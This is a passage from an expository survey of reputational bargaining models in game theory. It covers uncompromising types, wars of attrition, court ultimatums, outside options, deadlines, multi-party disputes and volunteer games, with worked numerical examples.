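If both countries were known to be rational, any efficient division that gave each at least what it could secure alone could be an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce add uncompromising types and have each player announce a plan at the start. Uncompromising players announce their plans truthfully, while rational players can abandon theirs later. As uncompromising types become rare, rational players' payoffs approach those of Nash's solution with threats. For this result, each side's possible types need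 only include one that always demands its Nash payoff and always carries out the Nash threat.

Rational players can secure almost that payoff by imitating this type, and more elaborate plans do not help their opponents. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that an opponent who follows a changing plan may concede faster at certain times. But over a long war of attrition, the player imitating the Nash type concedes with the higher total probability, and so is the first to establish a reputation for being uncompromising.

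### Players who look tough but give in

Truthful announcements let the opponent know that a player is either rational or exactly the type the player claims to be. Real negotiators can't be sure of this, because many people who call an offer final later improve it. Wolitzky drops the requirement that announcements be truthful and finds that almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium outcome.

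In the example of the two countries, if the only uncompromising type is a tough one that pollutes, demands 1 and never accepts less, two rational players get 1 each, however rare the tough type is. In a second case, nine tenths of uncompromising players are soft. They behave like the tough type at first, but at some random time they accept any offer that does not leave them below zero.

A rational player who imitates the tough type now looks more like a soft one. The opponent could accept the demand and get 1, or hold out for the whole 2. With an interest rate of 10 per cent a month, the opponent loses 0.1 a month by waiting. A concession would add 1, so the opponent is willing to wait if uncompromising players concede at a rate of 10 per cent a month. Wolitzky assumes that the soft players concede at exactly the speed that produces this overall rate.

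At that rate, it takes ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 months, until only the tough tenth of uncompromising players remain. The opponent then accepts the demand for 1. Discounted over 23 months, that 1 is worth only 0.1 at the start, so a rational player gains very little by imitating the tough type. Rational players therefore lose nothing by revealing that they are rational and agreeing at once on any division that gives each of them between 0.1 and 1.9.

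Making the uncompromising types rarer does not restore the unique outcome, because only the ratio of soft to tough types matters here. Wolitzky proves more generally that we can add uncompromising types to any existing set so that almost every efficient division that gives both players more than they could secure alone is an equilibrium outcome. We can do this without raising the total probability that a player is uncompromising or making any original type rarer by more than a fixed factor.

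A theorist therefore has to know which types exist and how common soft types are compared with tough ones. Abreu and Gul's limit result does not require this information. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that truthful announcements make no difference if every uncompromising type sticks to one demand and one action, because a player's first move then reveals the whole plan. The problem arises when types can change their behaviour without warning.

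Wolitzky also gives rational players a way to prove at the start that they are rational, but reports that the multiplicity persists without it. The example shows that Abreu and Pearce's prediction requires that bluffers who eventually give in be rare compared with the type that demands its Nash payoff. It does not show that real negotiations have this many equilibria, because its soft types concede at a conveniently chosen speed.

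### Uncertainty about patience

In the models so far, each player knows how patient the other is. In *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015), player 1's discount rate is known, but only player 2 knows whether player 2 is patient or impatient. Without uncompromising types, this game has many equilibria.

When uncompromising types make one demand at the start and never change it, bargaining leads to a single outcome as those types become rare. The players agree almost immediately, and player 1 gets about as much as if player 2 were certain to be patient. The probability that player 2 is patient doesn't affect this result, as long as it stays fixed above zero.

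For example, suppose player 1's discount rate is 0.30 a month, and player 2's is 0.10 if impatient and 0.03 if patient. Player 1 would get 25% of the pie if player 2 were certainly impatient, and about 9% if player 2 were certainly patient. Even with a 90% chance that player 2 is impatient, player 1 gets only about 9%.

This happens because almost all of a long war of attrition is fought against the patient type. Suppose player 1 demands 0.25, player 2 demands 0.8, and each has a reputation of one in a million. If player 2 were certain to be impatient, player 1's reputation would reach 1 first, after 9.2 months, compared with 11.5 months for player 2's.

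If a tenth of players 2 are patient, all the impatient ones concede in the first 1.9 months. From then on, player 1 has to concede only fast enough to keep a patient opponent willing to wait, so player 1's reputation grows less than a third as fast as before and would take 26 months to reach 1. Player 1 therefore concedes at the start with probability 0.999. When initial reputations are lower, the war of attrition lasts longer, but the impatient players still concede in the first 1.9 months.

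Abreu and colleagues then add uncompromising types of player 2 who stay silent for a while before making their first demand. Previously, silence would have shown that player 2 was rational, but now a rational player 2 can stay silent without losing credibility.

In the example, player 1 now opens with a demand of 0.25. Player 2 can accept and take 0.75, or wait 2.1 months and then demand 0.925, which player 1 will almost certainly accept. After that delay, 0.925 is worth 0.75 to an impatient player 2, who is therefore indifferent, and 0.87 to a patient player 2, who waits. Player 1 accepts the later demand because a player 2 who has waited that long is much more likely to be patient, and a patient player 2 would win the race.

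An impatient player 2 accepts the opening demand immediately about 90% of the time. Player 1's expected payoff is about 0.21, more than twice what it was when player 2 could not delay. Some of the pie is lost because a patient player 2 waits two months to show patience.

The probability of each type now matters. If player 2 is impatient with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9, separating the two types is not worthwhile for player 1, who asks for only 0.09 at the start and gets it immediately. If player 2 is almost certainly impatient, player 1's payoff is close to a quarter, whereas with types that cannot delay, any fixed chance that player 2 is patient reduces it to 0.09.

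In the limit, each version leads to essentially one set of payoffs, but the two sets differ. For the version with delayed demands, Abreu and colleagues needed a slightly stricter definition of equilibrium to show that player 1 chooses the best opening demand. This version seems more realistic, because a negotiator who is in no hurry can often show it by waiting. But the only delay it allows is in player 2's first demand, and Abreu and colleagues left for later work whether more complex types would change the outcome again.

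## Bargaining with courts, outside options, deadlines or several opponents

The unique outcome can also change or disappear in a different setting, even if uncompromising bargainers hold to one fixed demand. Real disputants can often go to court or leave for another partner, and they may face a deadline or a second dispute. Each of these changes the race between the two sides to build a reputation for being uncompromising.

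### Ultimatums and bluffs

Ekmekci and Zhang (2025), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, add a court to Abreu and Gul's war of attrition. Only uncompromising players have a good case. Player 1 can issue an ultimatum, and player 2 must then either yield or let the court decide. The model also applies to arbitration and war.

A player 1 with a good case needs time to find evidence or a lawyer, so chances to issue an ultimatum come at random, at a rate of γ_1 per month, and this player takes the first one. A rational player 1 can bluff at any time. An uncompromising player 2 always goes to court, where a rational player 1 gets no more than by conceding. Suppose the court also rejects a bluff against a rational player 2. Issuing an ultimatum costs player 1 a fraction c_1 of the disputed amount, α_1 + α_2 − 1, and going to court costs player 2 a fraction k_2 of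 it.

In equilibrium, a rational player 1 bluffs at the rate that makes an ultimatum genuine with probability 1 − k_2, which leaves a rational player 2 indifferent between yielding and going to court. Player 2 yields just often enough to make bluffing as good as conceding. If player 1 never bluffed, a rational player 2 would yield to every ultimatum, and bluffing would then be better than conceding. Too much bluffing would lead player 2 to always go to court, which would make bluffing worse than conceding. Once player 2's reputation passes 1 − c_1, bluffing is worse than conceding even if every rational player 2 yields, so player 1 stops bluffing.

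Ultimatums therefore leave rational players no better off than conceding would, and the concession rates are the same as without a court. But player 2 now also learns from the absence of an ultimatum. If μ_1 is player 1's reputation, it grows at the rate

λ_1 − γ_1 · (1 − μ_1/(1 − k_2))

while rational players bluff, and at λ_1 − γ_1 · (1 − μ_1) afterwards. At low reputations, a quiet month counts against player 1, because someone with a good case might have issued an ultimatum by then.

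The equilibrium is still unique, and both reputations still reach 1 on the same date. But we can no longer calculate the two exhaustion times separately, because the growth of player 1's reputation depends on when player 2's reputation stops the bluffing. Ekmekci and Zhang start from the end, where both reputations are 1, and trace them backwards. The resulting curve is like the one Kreps and Wilson drew, and it again determines the initial concession.

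We now set c_1 to 0.4 and k_2 to 0.3 in the earlier example, which has demands of 0.6 and 0.7, discount rates of 0.1 per month and starting probabilities of 0.05.

| Chances per month, γ_1 | Initial concession | Expected payoff, rational player 1 | Expected payoff, rational player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Player 2, 0.527 | 0.458 | 0.400 |
| 0.02 | Player 2, 0.403 | 0.421 | 0.400 |
| 0.05 | Player 2, 0.034 | 0.310 | 0.400 |
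| 0.10 | Player 1, 0.524 | 0.300 | 0.557 |
| 0.20 | Player 1, 0.812 | 0.300 | 0.643 |

Without a court, player 1 is the stronger bargainer. But if a player 1 with a good case could issue an ultimatum every ten months on average, a rational player 1 would be the weaker one.

The uniqueness result depends more on fixed demands than Abreu and Gul's does. With ultimatums, changing a demand is no longer always equivalent to conceding. Ekmekci and Zhang report that once player 2 reveals that they are rational, the game that follows may have several equilibria with different payoffs.

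### When a player gains from being able to issue ultimatums

The absence of an ultimatum helps player 1 if rational players bluff more often than players with a good case issue genuine ultimatums. This happens when player 1's reputation is above 1 − k_2 and player 2's is still below 1 − c_1. Suppose player 2 has a high cost of going to court, k_2 = 0.8, and player 1 has a low cost of issuing an ultimatum, c_1 = 0.1. If both players start with a reputation of 0.3, a rational player 1 expects a payoff of 0.38 without a court. With a court, this payoff rises to 0.50 as chances to issue a genuine ultimatum become very frequent, because player 2 then concedes at the start two thirds of the time.

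The gain is limited to a middle range of reputations. With these costs and very frequent chances, player 1 needs a starting probability between 0.2 and about 0.87 to gain. With the costs in the table, there is no such range. Player 1 also never gains if rational players have to wait for chances to bluff and those chances arrive at the same rate as they do for players with a good case.

Some American states, including California and Texas, bar lawyers from threatening criminal or disciplinary action during settlement talks. Ekmekci and Zhang suggest that the mixed effects of such threats help explain why states' rules differ. But they calculate payoffs only for rational players, who have no valid claim. Lawmakers presumably care more about people with valid claims, and the model doesn't specify those people's payoffs in court.

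Player 2 might also commit in advance to resist every ultimatum, as members of a defence alliance do. Nobody would then bluff, but player 2 would have to fight every genuine challenge. Ekmekci and Zhang find that the commitment can help a player 2 with a low reputation and hurt one whose reputation is high enough to deter bluffing without it. The commitment may make conflict more or less likely overall.

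The model also predicts that settlements suddenly become less frequent when bluffing stops. Ekmekci and Zhang report evidence that settlements peak mid-negotiation in baseball and ice hockey salary disputes that could go to arbitration.

### Shares when good cases are rare

As z_1 and z_2 go to zero at the same rate, player 1 wins the race if λ_1 − γ_1 is greater than λ_2. Reputations are low for most of a long race, so the missing ultimatum slows player 1 by almost the full γ_1 and the benefit from bluffing is negligible. The costs c_1 and k_2 therefore stop mattering. In the example, λ_1 is 0.133 and λ_2 is 0.1, so player 1 surrenders in the limit if genuine chances come more often than once in 30 months.

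If γ_1 is greater than λ_1, player 1's reputation cannot grow from a low level. Player 1 then surrenders in the limit regardless of the ratio of z_1 to z_2, whereas in the earlier models a suitable ratio could reverse the outcome.

When both players can choose from a fine range of demands, player 1's share approaches

r_2 / (max(r_1, γ_1) + r_2),

and player 2 gets the rest. With both discount rates at 0.1, each player gets half if γ_1 is 0.1 or less. Player 1's share falls to a third if γ_1 is 0.2 and a fifth if it is 0.4.

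Infrequent chances have no effect here because player 1 can offset them by demanding less. At γ_1 = 0.05, player 1 loses by demanding 0.6 against player 2's demand of 0.7 but wins by demanding 0.5. When γ_1 is above r_1, player 2 does best with the greediest available demand. A greedier demand enlarges the disputed amount, which slows both players' concessions but does not change the γ_1 subtracted from player 1's growth rate. In Abreu and Gul's model, by contrast, greed usually weakens a bargainer.

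### When both sides can issue ultimatums

The equilibrium is still unique if at least one player's chances arrive at a lower rate than that player concedes (γ_i < λ_i). In the example, this means that player 1 gets fewer than one chance every 7.5 months or player 2 gets fewer than one every 10 months.

If both players' chances come faster than that, the shared end date, by which all rational players must have conceded, can disappear. The 2021 draft by Ekmekci and Zhang describes two kinds of equilibrium in which this happens. In one, both players concede at the usual rates, but their reputations fall towards zero because neither has issued an ultimatum. In the other, reputations settle at constant levels below 1.

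Without that date, nothing determines the probability of an initial concession. When both starting reputations are low, either player can concede at the start with any sufficiently small probability, so there is a continuum of equilibria, as in the basic game. Multiple equilibria remain even as good cases become rarer. In the limit, the players may agree immediately, or each may get only what conceding would bring. Easier access to the courts can therefore prolong disputes.

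### Outside options

In the court model, a player convinced that the opponent will never give in still does best to concede. In Compte and Jehiel's 2002 paper, as Fanning and Wolitzky summarise it, two players make alternating offers, each may be fixed on one demand, and either can leave at any time for an outside option that is better than conceding to an opponent who will never give in.

Suppose player 1 demands 0.6 and player 2 demands 0.7. Each would get 0.5 in Rubinstein's model and 0.45 by leaving. Conceding would give player 1 only 0.3 and player 2 only 0.4, so a player who became certain that the opponent was uncompromising would leave. A rational player whom the opponent believed with certainty to be uncompromising would drive the opponent away and get 0.45, less than the 0.5 from revealing rationality at the start and agreeing on an equal split.

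In the only equilibrium, rational players do that. This result holds whenever each player's outside option is worth more than conceding but less than the Rubinstein share. The equilibrium is still unique, but it no longer involves a war of attrition, and the outcome is no longer independent of the bargaining procedure, as it was in Abreu and Gul's model.

Fanning and Wolitzky think this criticism matters most when the uncompromising types are few and greedy. If player 1 could imitate a type that demands 0.52, player 2 would get 0.48 by conceding, which is better than leaving. When players have a wide choice of demands and uncompromising types are rare, rational players' demands add up to almost exactly 1, so no outside option can be better than conceding but worse than agreeing.

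An outside option may consist of bargaining with someone else. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci in which firms and workers can return to a market and find new partners. If searching costs almost nothing and the two sides enter the market at the same rate, nobody makes an initial concession. If one side did, the other side would do better by returning to the market than by conceding, so it would leave. With demands of 0.6 and 0.7, the two sides together get only 0.7 of the pie, even when uncompromising types are very rare.

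In Selçuk Özyurt's model of two competing sellers, a buyer can use one seller's lower price as an outside option when bargaining with the other. A wide range of prices is then possible even when the chance of an uncompromising type is tiny.

### Deadlines

A deadline makes waiting more expensive as it approaches. In Jack Fanning's 2016 model, which Fanning and Wolitzky also summarise, the players get nothing if they have not agreed by a deadline that falls at a random time within a fixed period. Let h be the probability per month that the deadline falls now, given that it has not fallen yet. Waiting now puts at risk the whole share that player i would get by conceding, as well as the interest on it, so player j's concession rate becomes

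λ_j = (r_i + h)(1 − α_j) / (α_1 + α_2 − 1).

As the deadline nears, h becomes so large that the discount rates hardly matter, and the player with the smaller demand concedes and builds a reputation faster.

Suppose r_1 is 0.05 and r_2 is 0.10, so that the ideal shares without a deadline are 2/3 and 1/3. If player 1 demands 0.7 and player 2 demands 0.5, player 1 wins the race without a deadline. If a deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 24 months, player 2's reputation grows faster from the outset, and player 2 wins.

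As uncompromising types become rare, the race lasts until close to the last possible deadline. If many fixed demands are available, each player can then secure nearly half the pie, however impatient they are, which leaves essentially one outcome. But the limiting outcome may arise only when uncompromising types are extremely rare. If player 1 demands 0.6 instead of 0.7, for example, player 2 wins only when the starting probabilities of these types are below about one in ten billion.

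If some uncompromising types instead change their demands over time, following the offers that rational players would make in an alternating-offers game with this deadline, then imitating those types becomes the best plan and the limiting shares change. In Abreu and Pearce's model, by contrast, types with changing plans made no difference.

When demands are fixed, players agree mostly at the start or near the deadline, and some never agree. Fanning and Wolitzky note that agreements also cluster near deadlines in bargaining experiments.

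In a 2018 model, Fanning considers a date on which the players learn how much continued delay will hurt each of them, such as the date of an election that could weaken either party in a legislature. Rational players make incompatible demands and wait for the date, each hoping that delay will turn out to hurt the other more. Offering a compromise does not end the wait, because it gives the opponent something better to fall back on. Delay often remains even when uncompromising types are very rare and players can choose from many demands.

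### A seller whose cost is private

In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, an equally patient buyer and seller bargain over an object worth 1 to the buyer. Only the seller knows whether producing it costs a little or a lot. The buyer names a price, and the seller either accepts it or starts a war of attrition by naming a higher one. Uncompromising types are very rare, but for nearly every price there is a type that insists on it.

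Suppose the cost is either 0.1 or 0.6. The buyer can offer 0.8, which splits the gain equally with a high-cost seller. Both kinds of seller accept, and the buyer keeps 0.2. The buyer can instead offer 0.55, which splits the gain equally with a low-cost seller. A low-cost seller accepts, leaving the buyer 0.45, but a high-cost seller would lose money at that price and so will never concede. That seller demands the full 1, which the buyer eventually pays, gaining nothing. The lower offer is better for the buyer if the chance of a low cost is above 0.2/0.45, or about 44 per cent.

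The lower offer also causes delay. A low-cost seller would earn 0.45 by accepting it and 0.9 by holding out for a price of 1, so the buyer must pay the higher price late enough to halve the seller's gain from it. At a discount rate of 0.1 per month, this takes about seven months. The paper proves that such delay arises when the two costs are far enough apart and a low cost is likely enough. In the model of Abreu and colleagues, where only patience was private, the uninformed player could not separate the types this way because even a patient opponent would eventually concede.

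Now suppose that before bargaining the seller secretly decides whether to pay 0.4 for the technology that lowers its cost from 0.6 to 0.1. If the buyer always offered 0.8, the technology would gain the seller 0.5, so the seller would adopt it, and the buyer would then do better to offer 0.55. If the buyer always offered 0.55, a low-cost seller would earn 0.45 and a high-cost seller 0.2 after the delay. The technology would then gain the seller only 0.25, so the seller would not adopt it, and the buyer would do better to offer 0.8. In equilibrium, therefore, the seller adopts 44 per cent of the time and the buyer randomises between the two offers, even though the technology always saves more than it costs.

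These results depend on the buyer making the first offer. If the seller did, the offer could signal the cost, and the game would have several equilibria.

### Repeated games

A war of attrition can also arise without bargaining over a pie. *Reputation with Long Run Players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2008) studies two equally patient players who repeat the same game indefinitely, moving in turn within each round. In one example, both want to coordinate, but each prefers a different arrangement. The player who gets their way earns 2 per round and the other earns 1, but both earn 0 while each insists. Without uncompromising types, such games usually have a vast range of equilibria. If the only uncompromising type each player may be is one that always insists, every equilibrium approaches that of a single war of attrition as the rounds become shorter. The proof requires that a player known to be rational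 gives way almost at once, which holds only for certain games. *A two-sided reputation result with long-run players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2013) proves this convergence for a class of games that excludes those where both players want the same outcome.

### One player against two opponents

A government may negotiate with several groups of creditors at once, and a firm with several unions. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central player, C, who has separate disputes with A and B. All three players have the same discount rate, and both sides of each dispute demand the same share, α. C is either uncompromising in both disputes or rational in both, and everyone sees every concession.

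If C concedes to A, B learns that C is rational. A player known to be rational always concedes immediately to an opponent who may be uncompromising, so C then concedes to B too. C therefore cannot concede to one opponent and hold out against the other. If B concedes first, A and C fight an ordinary war of attrition with the reputations they have by then.

The link between the disputes changes nobody's expected payoff unless A or B alone has the highest starting reputation. Suppose it is A. At first, A does not concede at all and strictly prefers to wait, because if B gives in, C will have a lower reputation than A and may concede to A at once.

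While A waits, C can gain only from a concession by B, but holding out delays what C would get from conceding in both disputes. If the dispute with A is worth π times the dispute with B, C loses 1 + π times as much by waiting as it would against B alone. B must therefore concede 1 + π times as fast to keep C willing to wait. C concedes at the ordinary rate. Once the reputations of B and C have both reached the level of A's, all three concede at the ordinary rate until all reputations reach 1 together.

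The initial concession must be such that B and C catch up with A at the same moment. Whichever of them would otherwise catch up later concedes with some probability at the start. Because B concedes faster, B's reputation also grows faster, so B often needs to make little or no initial concession, and C may have to make it instead.

For example, suppose the two disputes are equally valuable, everyone demands 0.6, and A, B and C are uncompromising with probabilities 0.3, 0.05 and 0.1. If the disputes were separate, C would concede to A at the start with probability 0.67, and B would concede to C with probability 0.5. When the disputes are linked, B does not concede at the start, and C concedes to both opponents with probability 0.18.

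| Rational player | Expected payoff, separate disputes | Expected payoff, linked disputes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.533 | 0.478 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.437 |
| C, both disputes together | 0.900 | 0.800 |

C loses all the advantage it would have had over B. A loses too, because C is now much less likely to concede at the start. B gains despite having the lowest reputation, and gains more when C has more at stake elsewhere. If the dispute with A were worth three times as much, C would concede at the start with probability 0.48, and B's expected payoff would be 0.496.

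Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that A loses from the link whenever A alone has the highest reputation. C loses if its reputation lies between those of A and B, and neither gains nor loses if its reputation is the lowest or tied with B's for lowest. B never loses. C's loss does not vanish as uncompromising types become rare, provided the ratios between the three probabilities stay fixed, and in the example it remains 0.1. But this limit assumes that the players are equally patient and make equal demands, which is also the special case in which fixed ratios still matter in a dispute between two players.

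The equilibrium is unique among those in which no player has a positive probability of conceding at any single moment after the start. Abreu and Gul prove that this condition must hold, whereas Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser assume it in their main text. The latter add that a separate proof extends uniqueness to equilibria with finitely many such moments.

C can be even worse off if the disputes are held one after the other, or if B can see that A and C have settled but not who gave in. Any settlement then makes B think C is more likely to be rational, since an uncompromising C settles only when A gives in. In both variants, C may have to concede with some probability at the start even when all three begin with equal reputations. With three opponents, concession rates change over time. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser solved only a numerical example of this case, in which the central player again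 lost and the weakest opponent gained.

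## Groups in which one member must give way

In some contests among three or more players, one concession ends the contest for everyone. Kambe (2019), in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, studies a group that needs one volunteer, such as former classmates who want someone to organise a reunion. Every member would rather someone else did it. Here conceding means volunteering, and an uncompromising player is one who cannot do the job, perhaps because a relative is ill, and cannot prove this to the others.

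Suppose that three companies want a lobbying campaign that one of them must lead. The campaign is worth V_i to player i, and leading it costs c_i. A rational player i who volunteers now gets V_i − c_i. Waiting for a short time dt delays this gain, which costs r_i(V_i − c_i) dt, but saves c_i if someone else volunteers in the meantime. Player i is therefore indifferent when the others' concession rates add up to

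b_i = r_i(V_i − c_i)/c_i,

which Kambe calls the player's threshold rate. If leading costs 1, the discount rate is 0.1 per month and the campaign is worth 6, 5 and 4 to the three players, the threshold rates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Player 1, who wants the campaign most, loses most from delay and is in the weakest position.

### Active and passive players

With two players, each player's threshold rate determines the other's concession rate. With three, it determines only the sum of the other two rates, and a player may leave the volunteering to the others for a while. Kambe calls a player active while they volunteer at a positive rate, and passive while they have no chance of volunteering but may do so later. A player is exhausted once every rational version of them has volunteered.

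If n players are active, each must face a combined rate from the others equal to their own threshold. Adding up these n conditions counts every concession rate n − 1 times, so the combined rate of all active players is

Λ = (sum of the active players' b_j)/(n − 1),

and each active player concedes at rate λ_i = Λ − b_i. At least two players must be active, because a lone active player would have nobody to wait for.

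If each player is uncompromising with probability 0.1, player 1 volunteers at the start with probability 0.602. If player 1 does not volunteer then, the concession rates are as follows.

| Period (months) | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.54 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1.54 to 9.21 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Player 3 waits at first because the other two volunteer at a combined rate of 0.9, three times what player 3 needs. When player 3 becomes active, the combined rate of all active players falls. Player 1 still needs a rate of 0.5 from the others, so player 2 must slow down by the 0.3 that player 3 now supplies. Player 1 must also slow down by 0.3, because the rate player 2 needs from the others hasn't changed either. Kambe proves that the combined rate never rises during a contest and falls whenever the set of active players changes.

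Player 3 cannot stay passive until the others are exhausted. If it did, a rational player 3 would volunteer as soon as they were exhausted, so players 1 and 2 would have held on until then.

Player 1 leads the campaign 75 per cent of the time, player 2 20 per cent and player 3 5 per cent. In one case in a thousand, all three are uncompromising and nobody leads it.

### Building the path backward

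As with two players, the rational types must all run out by some finite date T. Kambe starts from that date and works backward.

At T, the probability that player i has not volunteered is z_i = 0.1. Going back in time, this probability grows at rate λ_i until it reaches 1, when the player became active. Player 3's probability reaches 1 first, 7.68 months before the end. Before then, only players 1 and 2 are active, at their higher rates, and player 2's probability reaches 1 another 1.54 months earlier.

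| Time (months) | Player 1 has not volunteered | Player 2 has not volunteered | Player 3 has not volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.21 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1.54 | 0.215 | 0.464 | 1 |
| Just after the start | 0.398 | 1 | 1 |

Only player 1 is now left, and a contest needs at least two players, so this must be time 0. Player 1's initial concession accounts for the difference between 0.398 and 1.

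This path is unique only if each backward step uniquely determines which players were active just before. In Kambe's analysis, they are the largest possible group in which every member's concession rate would be positive, found by adding exhausted players in order from the lowest threshold rate to the highest. The group must be the largest because a player who could have belonged to it cannot have been exhausted earlier. The combined rate at that earlier moment would have been above the player's threshold, so a rational version of that player would have preferred to wait.

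With two players, both must be exhausted at the same moment. In a larger group, only the last active players must be.

Suppose the campaign is worth 11 to player 1, so that the threshold rates are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3. Player 1 will now wait only if players 2 and 3 concede at a combined rate of 1.0. But if all three were active, player 2 would have to concede more slowly than 0.3 to keep player 3 indifferent, and player 3 more slowly than 0.4 to keep player 2 indifferent, so their combined rate would be below 0.7. Player 1 therefore fights only player 2, who concedes at a rate of 1.0, and player 1 is exhausted after 0.58 months. Player 3 then becomes active, and players 2 and 3 fight on until month 6.33.

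A rational player may be certain to concede at the start. If the thresholds are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4, player 1 concedes immediately if rational. This could not happen with two players, because if player 1 stayed, the opponent would conclude that player 1 would never concede and would give in at once. With three, players 2 and 3 would instead fight each other, conceding at a combined rate of only 0.8, which is too slow to make waiting worthwhile for player 1.

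### How an extra member affects the start

Without player 3, players 1 and 2 would play the ordinary two-player game, and player 1 would volunteer at the start with probability 0.369 instead of 0.602. Player 3's presence therefore makes it more likely that someone volunteers immediately, even though player 3 never volunteers in the first month and a half.

Once player 3 becomes active, the other two players' rates fall by the same amount, which is a larger fraction of player 1's rate than of player 2's. Player 1's rate is four fifths of player 2's while only those two are active, but half of it once all three are. Player 1's reputation would therefore fall further behind, so player 1 needs a larger initial concession to catch up.

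The group of three is more likely than the pair to have found a volunteer by any date in the first three months. By 4.6 months, however, the pair would have found one with probability 99 per cent, compared with 98.4 per cent for the group of three.

Kambe proves that adding a member with the lowest threshold raises the initial concession if the two highest thresholds differ and all the players, including the new one, have similar enough thresholds to be exhausted together. Without that similarity, the addition can lower the initial concession. For example, with thresholds of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 and every z_i again at 0.1, player 1 volunteers at the start with probability 0.749. Adding a fourth player identical to player 3 lowers this to 0.602, the same as with players 1 and 2 alone. Players 3 and 4 can now continue a contest between themselves, so player 2 no longer has to fight player 3 after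 finishing with player 1.

The starting probabilities also affect who makes the initial concession. Player 1 makes any such concession as long as players with higher thresholds are no more likely to be uncompromising than those with lower ones. Kambe defends this assumption by arguing that members who value the project more have more reason to make sure they can do the job. If player 2 in the original example were uncompromising with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, player 2 would make the initial concession, with probability 0.684.

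If all three players have the same starting probability z of being uncompromising, player 1 in the original example concedes immediately with probability 1 − z^0.4. This probability rises from 0.602 when z is 0.1 to 0.842 when z is 0.01 and 0.975 when z is 0.0001. As in the two-player game, the weakest player almost always gives way immediately once uncompromising types are rare enough.

Kambe compares this open meeting with a formal one, in which members say in a fixed order whether they will volunteer and the project fails if all decline. If members are likely enough to be able to do the job, everyone except the last declines, and the last volunteers if able. In the original example, putting player 1 last gives the three companies a total expected benefit of 12.6, compared with 13.4 from the open meeting. But if all three companies were like player 1, nobody would concede at the start of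 the open meeting, and the formal meeting would be slightly better, at 15.3 compared with 15.0. The formal meeting works only if the group gives up when the last member declines. Kambe notes that real groups often resume the search, which brings back the war of attrition.

### What is undetermined without uncompromising members

If every player is certain to be rational, a group has even more equilibria than the two-player game. With two players, the equilibrium conditions determine the later concession rates but not the probability of concession at the start. In a group, they also don't determine which players take part.

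With thresholds of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, any two players can fight forever while the third never volunteers. For example, players 2 and 3 can volunteer at a combined rate of 0.7. This exceeds player 1's threshold of 0.5, so player 1 waits despite wanting the campaign most. Kambe adds that when thresholds are similar, players can also join at arbitrary times. A chance that each player never concedes removes these equilibria because every player's rational type must then eventually concede, even if that player would otherwise have been willing to wait forever.

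Wang looks for an equilibrium in which every player concedes at a constant rate from the start. Such an equilibrium always exists with two players, but it may not with three or more. For example, if the thresholds are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, the formula gives player 1 a concession rate of −0.15, but a rate cannot be negative.

Wang's example of three firms in a market for two shows how much uncompromising types can change the prediction. The analysis of volunteers applies because one exit ends the contest and the two remaining firms do not care which rival left. A firm's threshold is its loss during the contest divided by its gain from winning, which is 0.12 for the most efficient firm, 0.17 for the middle one and 0.22 for the least efficient. Giving each firm a 5 per cent chance of never leaving lowers the probability that the most efficient firm leaves from 52 to 2 per cent, and raises the probability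 that the least efficient firm leaves from 14 to 85 per cent. The least efficient firm then leaves at the start three quarters of the time.

### Volunteers whose values are private

Li studies the same problem when the costs of providing the good are known, but each player's value for it is private and can lie anywhere in a range. The uncompromising types in this model are players who value the good at less than their cost of providing it. Li assumes that every player has some chance of being one.

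The pattern resembles Kambe's. At most one player may provide the good at time 0, at least two are active from the start, and each of the others may have a waiting period during which they would not provide the good even at their highest possible value.

For example, suppose that providing the good costs 1, the discount rate is 0.1 per month, and the values of players 1, 2 and 3 are uniformly distributed from 0 to 4, 0 to 3 and 0 to 2, respectively. Player 1 provides the good immediately if they value it above 3, which happens with probability one quarter. After that, only players 1 and 2 might provide it until 2.9 months have passed, when player 3 might too. From then on, players with the same value would provide it at the same time. Someone who values the good at 1.5 would provide it after 11 months, and someone who values it at 1.01 only after 81 months.

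Players with values just above the cost wait arbitrarily long, so the types willing to provide the good never run out, and there is no final date from which to work backward. Li instead uses the share of each player's remaining types that could still provide the good. These shares must all approach zero, and they can do so together in only one proportion. If one player falls behind, the others must provide faster to keep that player waiting, but the player who is behind cannot speed up without making the others prefer to wait, so the gap widens. Only one path avoids this, and Li traces it backward to the start.

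Li's model gives less reason to expect that adding members helps. In the example, delay destroys a quarter of the good's value on average, with or without player 3. Player 3 might provide the good, but players 1 and 2 wait longer in response, and the two effects cancel exactly. With other distributions, either effect can be larger. When all players have the same cost and discount rate, the share lost in a very large population approaches the cost divided by the highest value a player might have, so delay does not disappear as the number of potential volunteers grows.

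A player is also at a disadvantage if others think it is likely to care a lot. If two players have the same range of possible values but one is more likely to have a high value, that player provides earlier at every value, because the others expect it to and wait. Li applies the model to the Mekong River, where attackers killed 13 crew members of two Chinese cargo ships in 2011. China then took the lead in organising patrols with Thailand, Laos and Myanmar. Li's explanation is that the attack raised the value China might place on security there. But a government might respond to such an attack even if it had not been waiting for others to act, so the episode is weak evidence for the model.

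### Contests that need several exits

Sometimes more than one player must give way. Levin considers five players with known stakes who compete for two prizes. Three may leave immediately, or two may leave and the other three fight. All five may also fight until one leaves, after which two more leave at once. In that case, the winners depend on who left first.

Bulow and Klemperer (1998), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, give the players private values instead. N + K players compete for N prizes, so K must leave. The result depends on how much the delay still burdens players after they give up. Levin illustrates this with a faculty meeting that cannot end until five people have agreed to join a committee. Volunteers who must stay and listen bear the full burden of the meeting until it ends, while volunteers who can do other work during it bear only part.

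When players who have given up still pay the full cost, each player's quitting time does not depend on K or on how many others have already quit. A player about to quit knows they will lose, so they care only about how long the contest will last. They would quit earlier or later if doing so shortened the contest, so in equilibrium when they quit must not affect its length.

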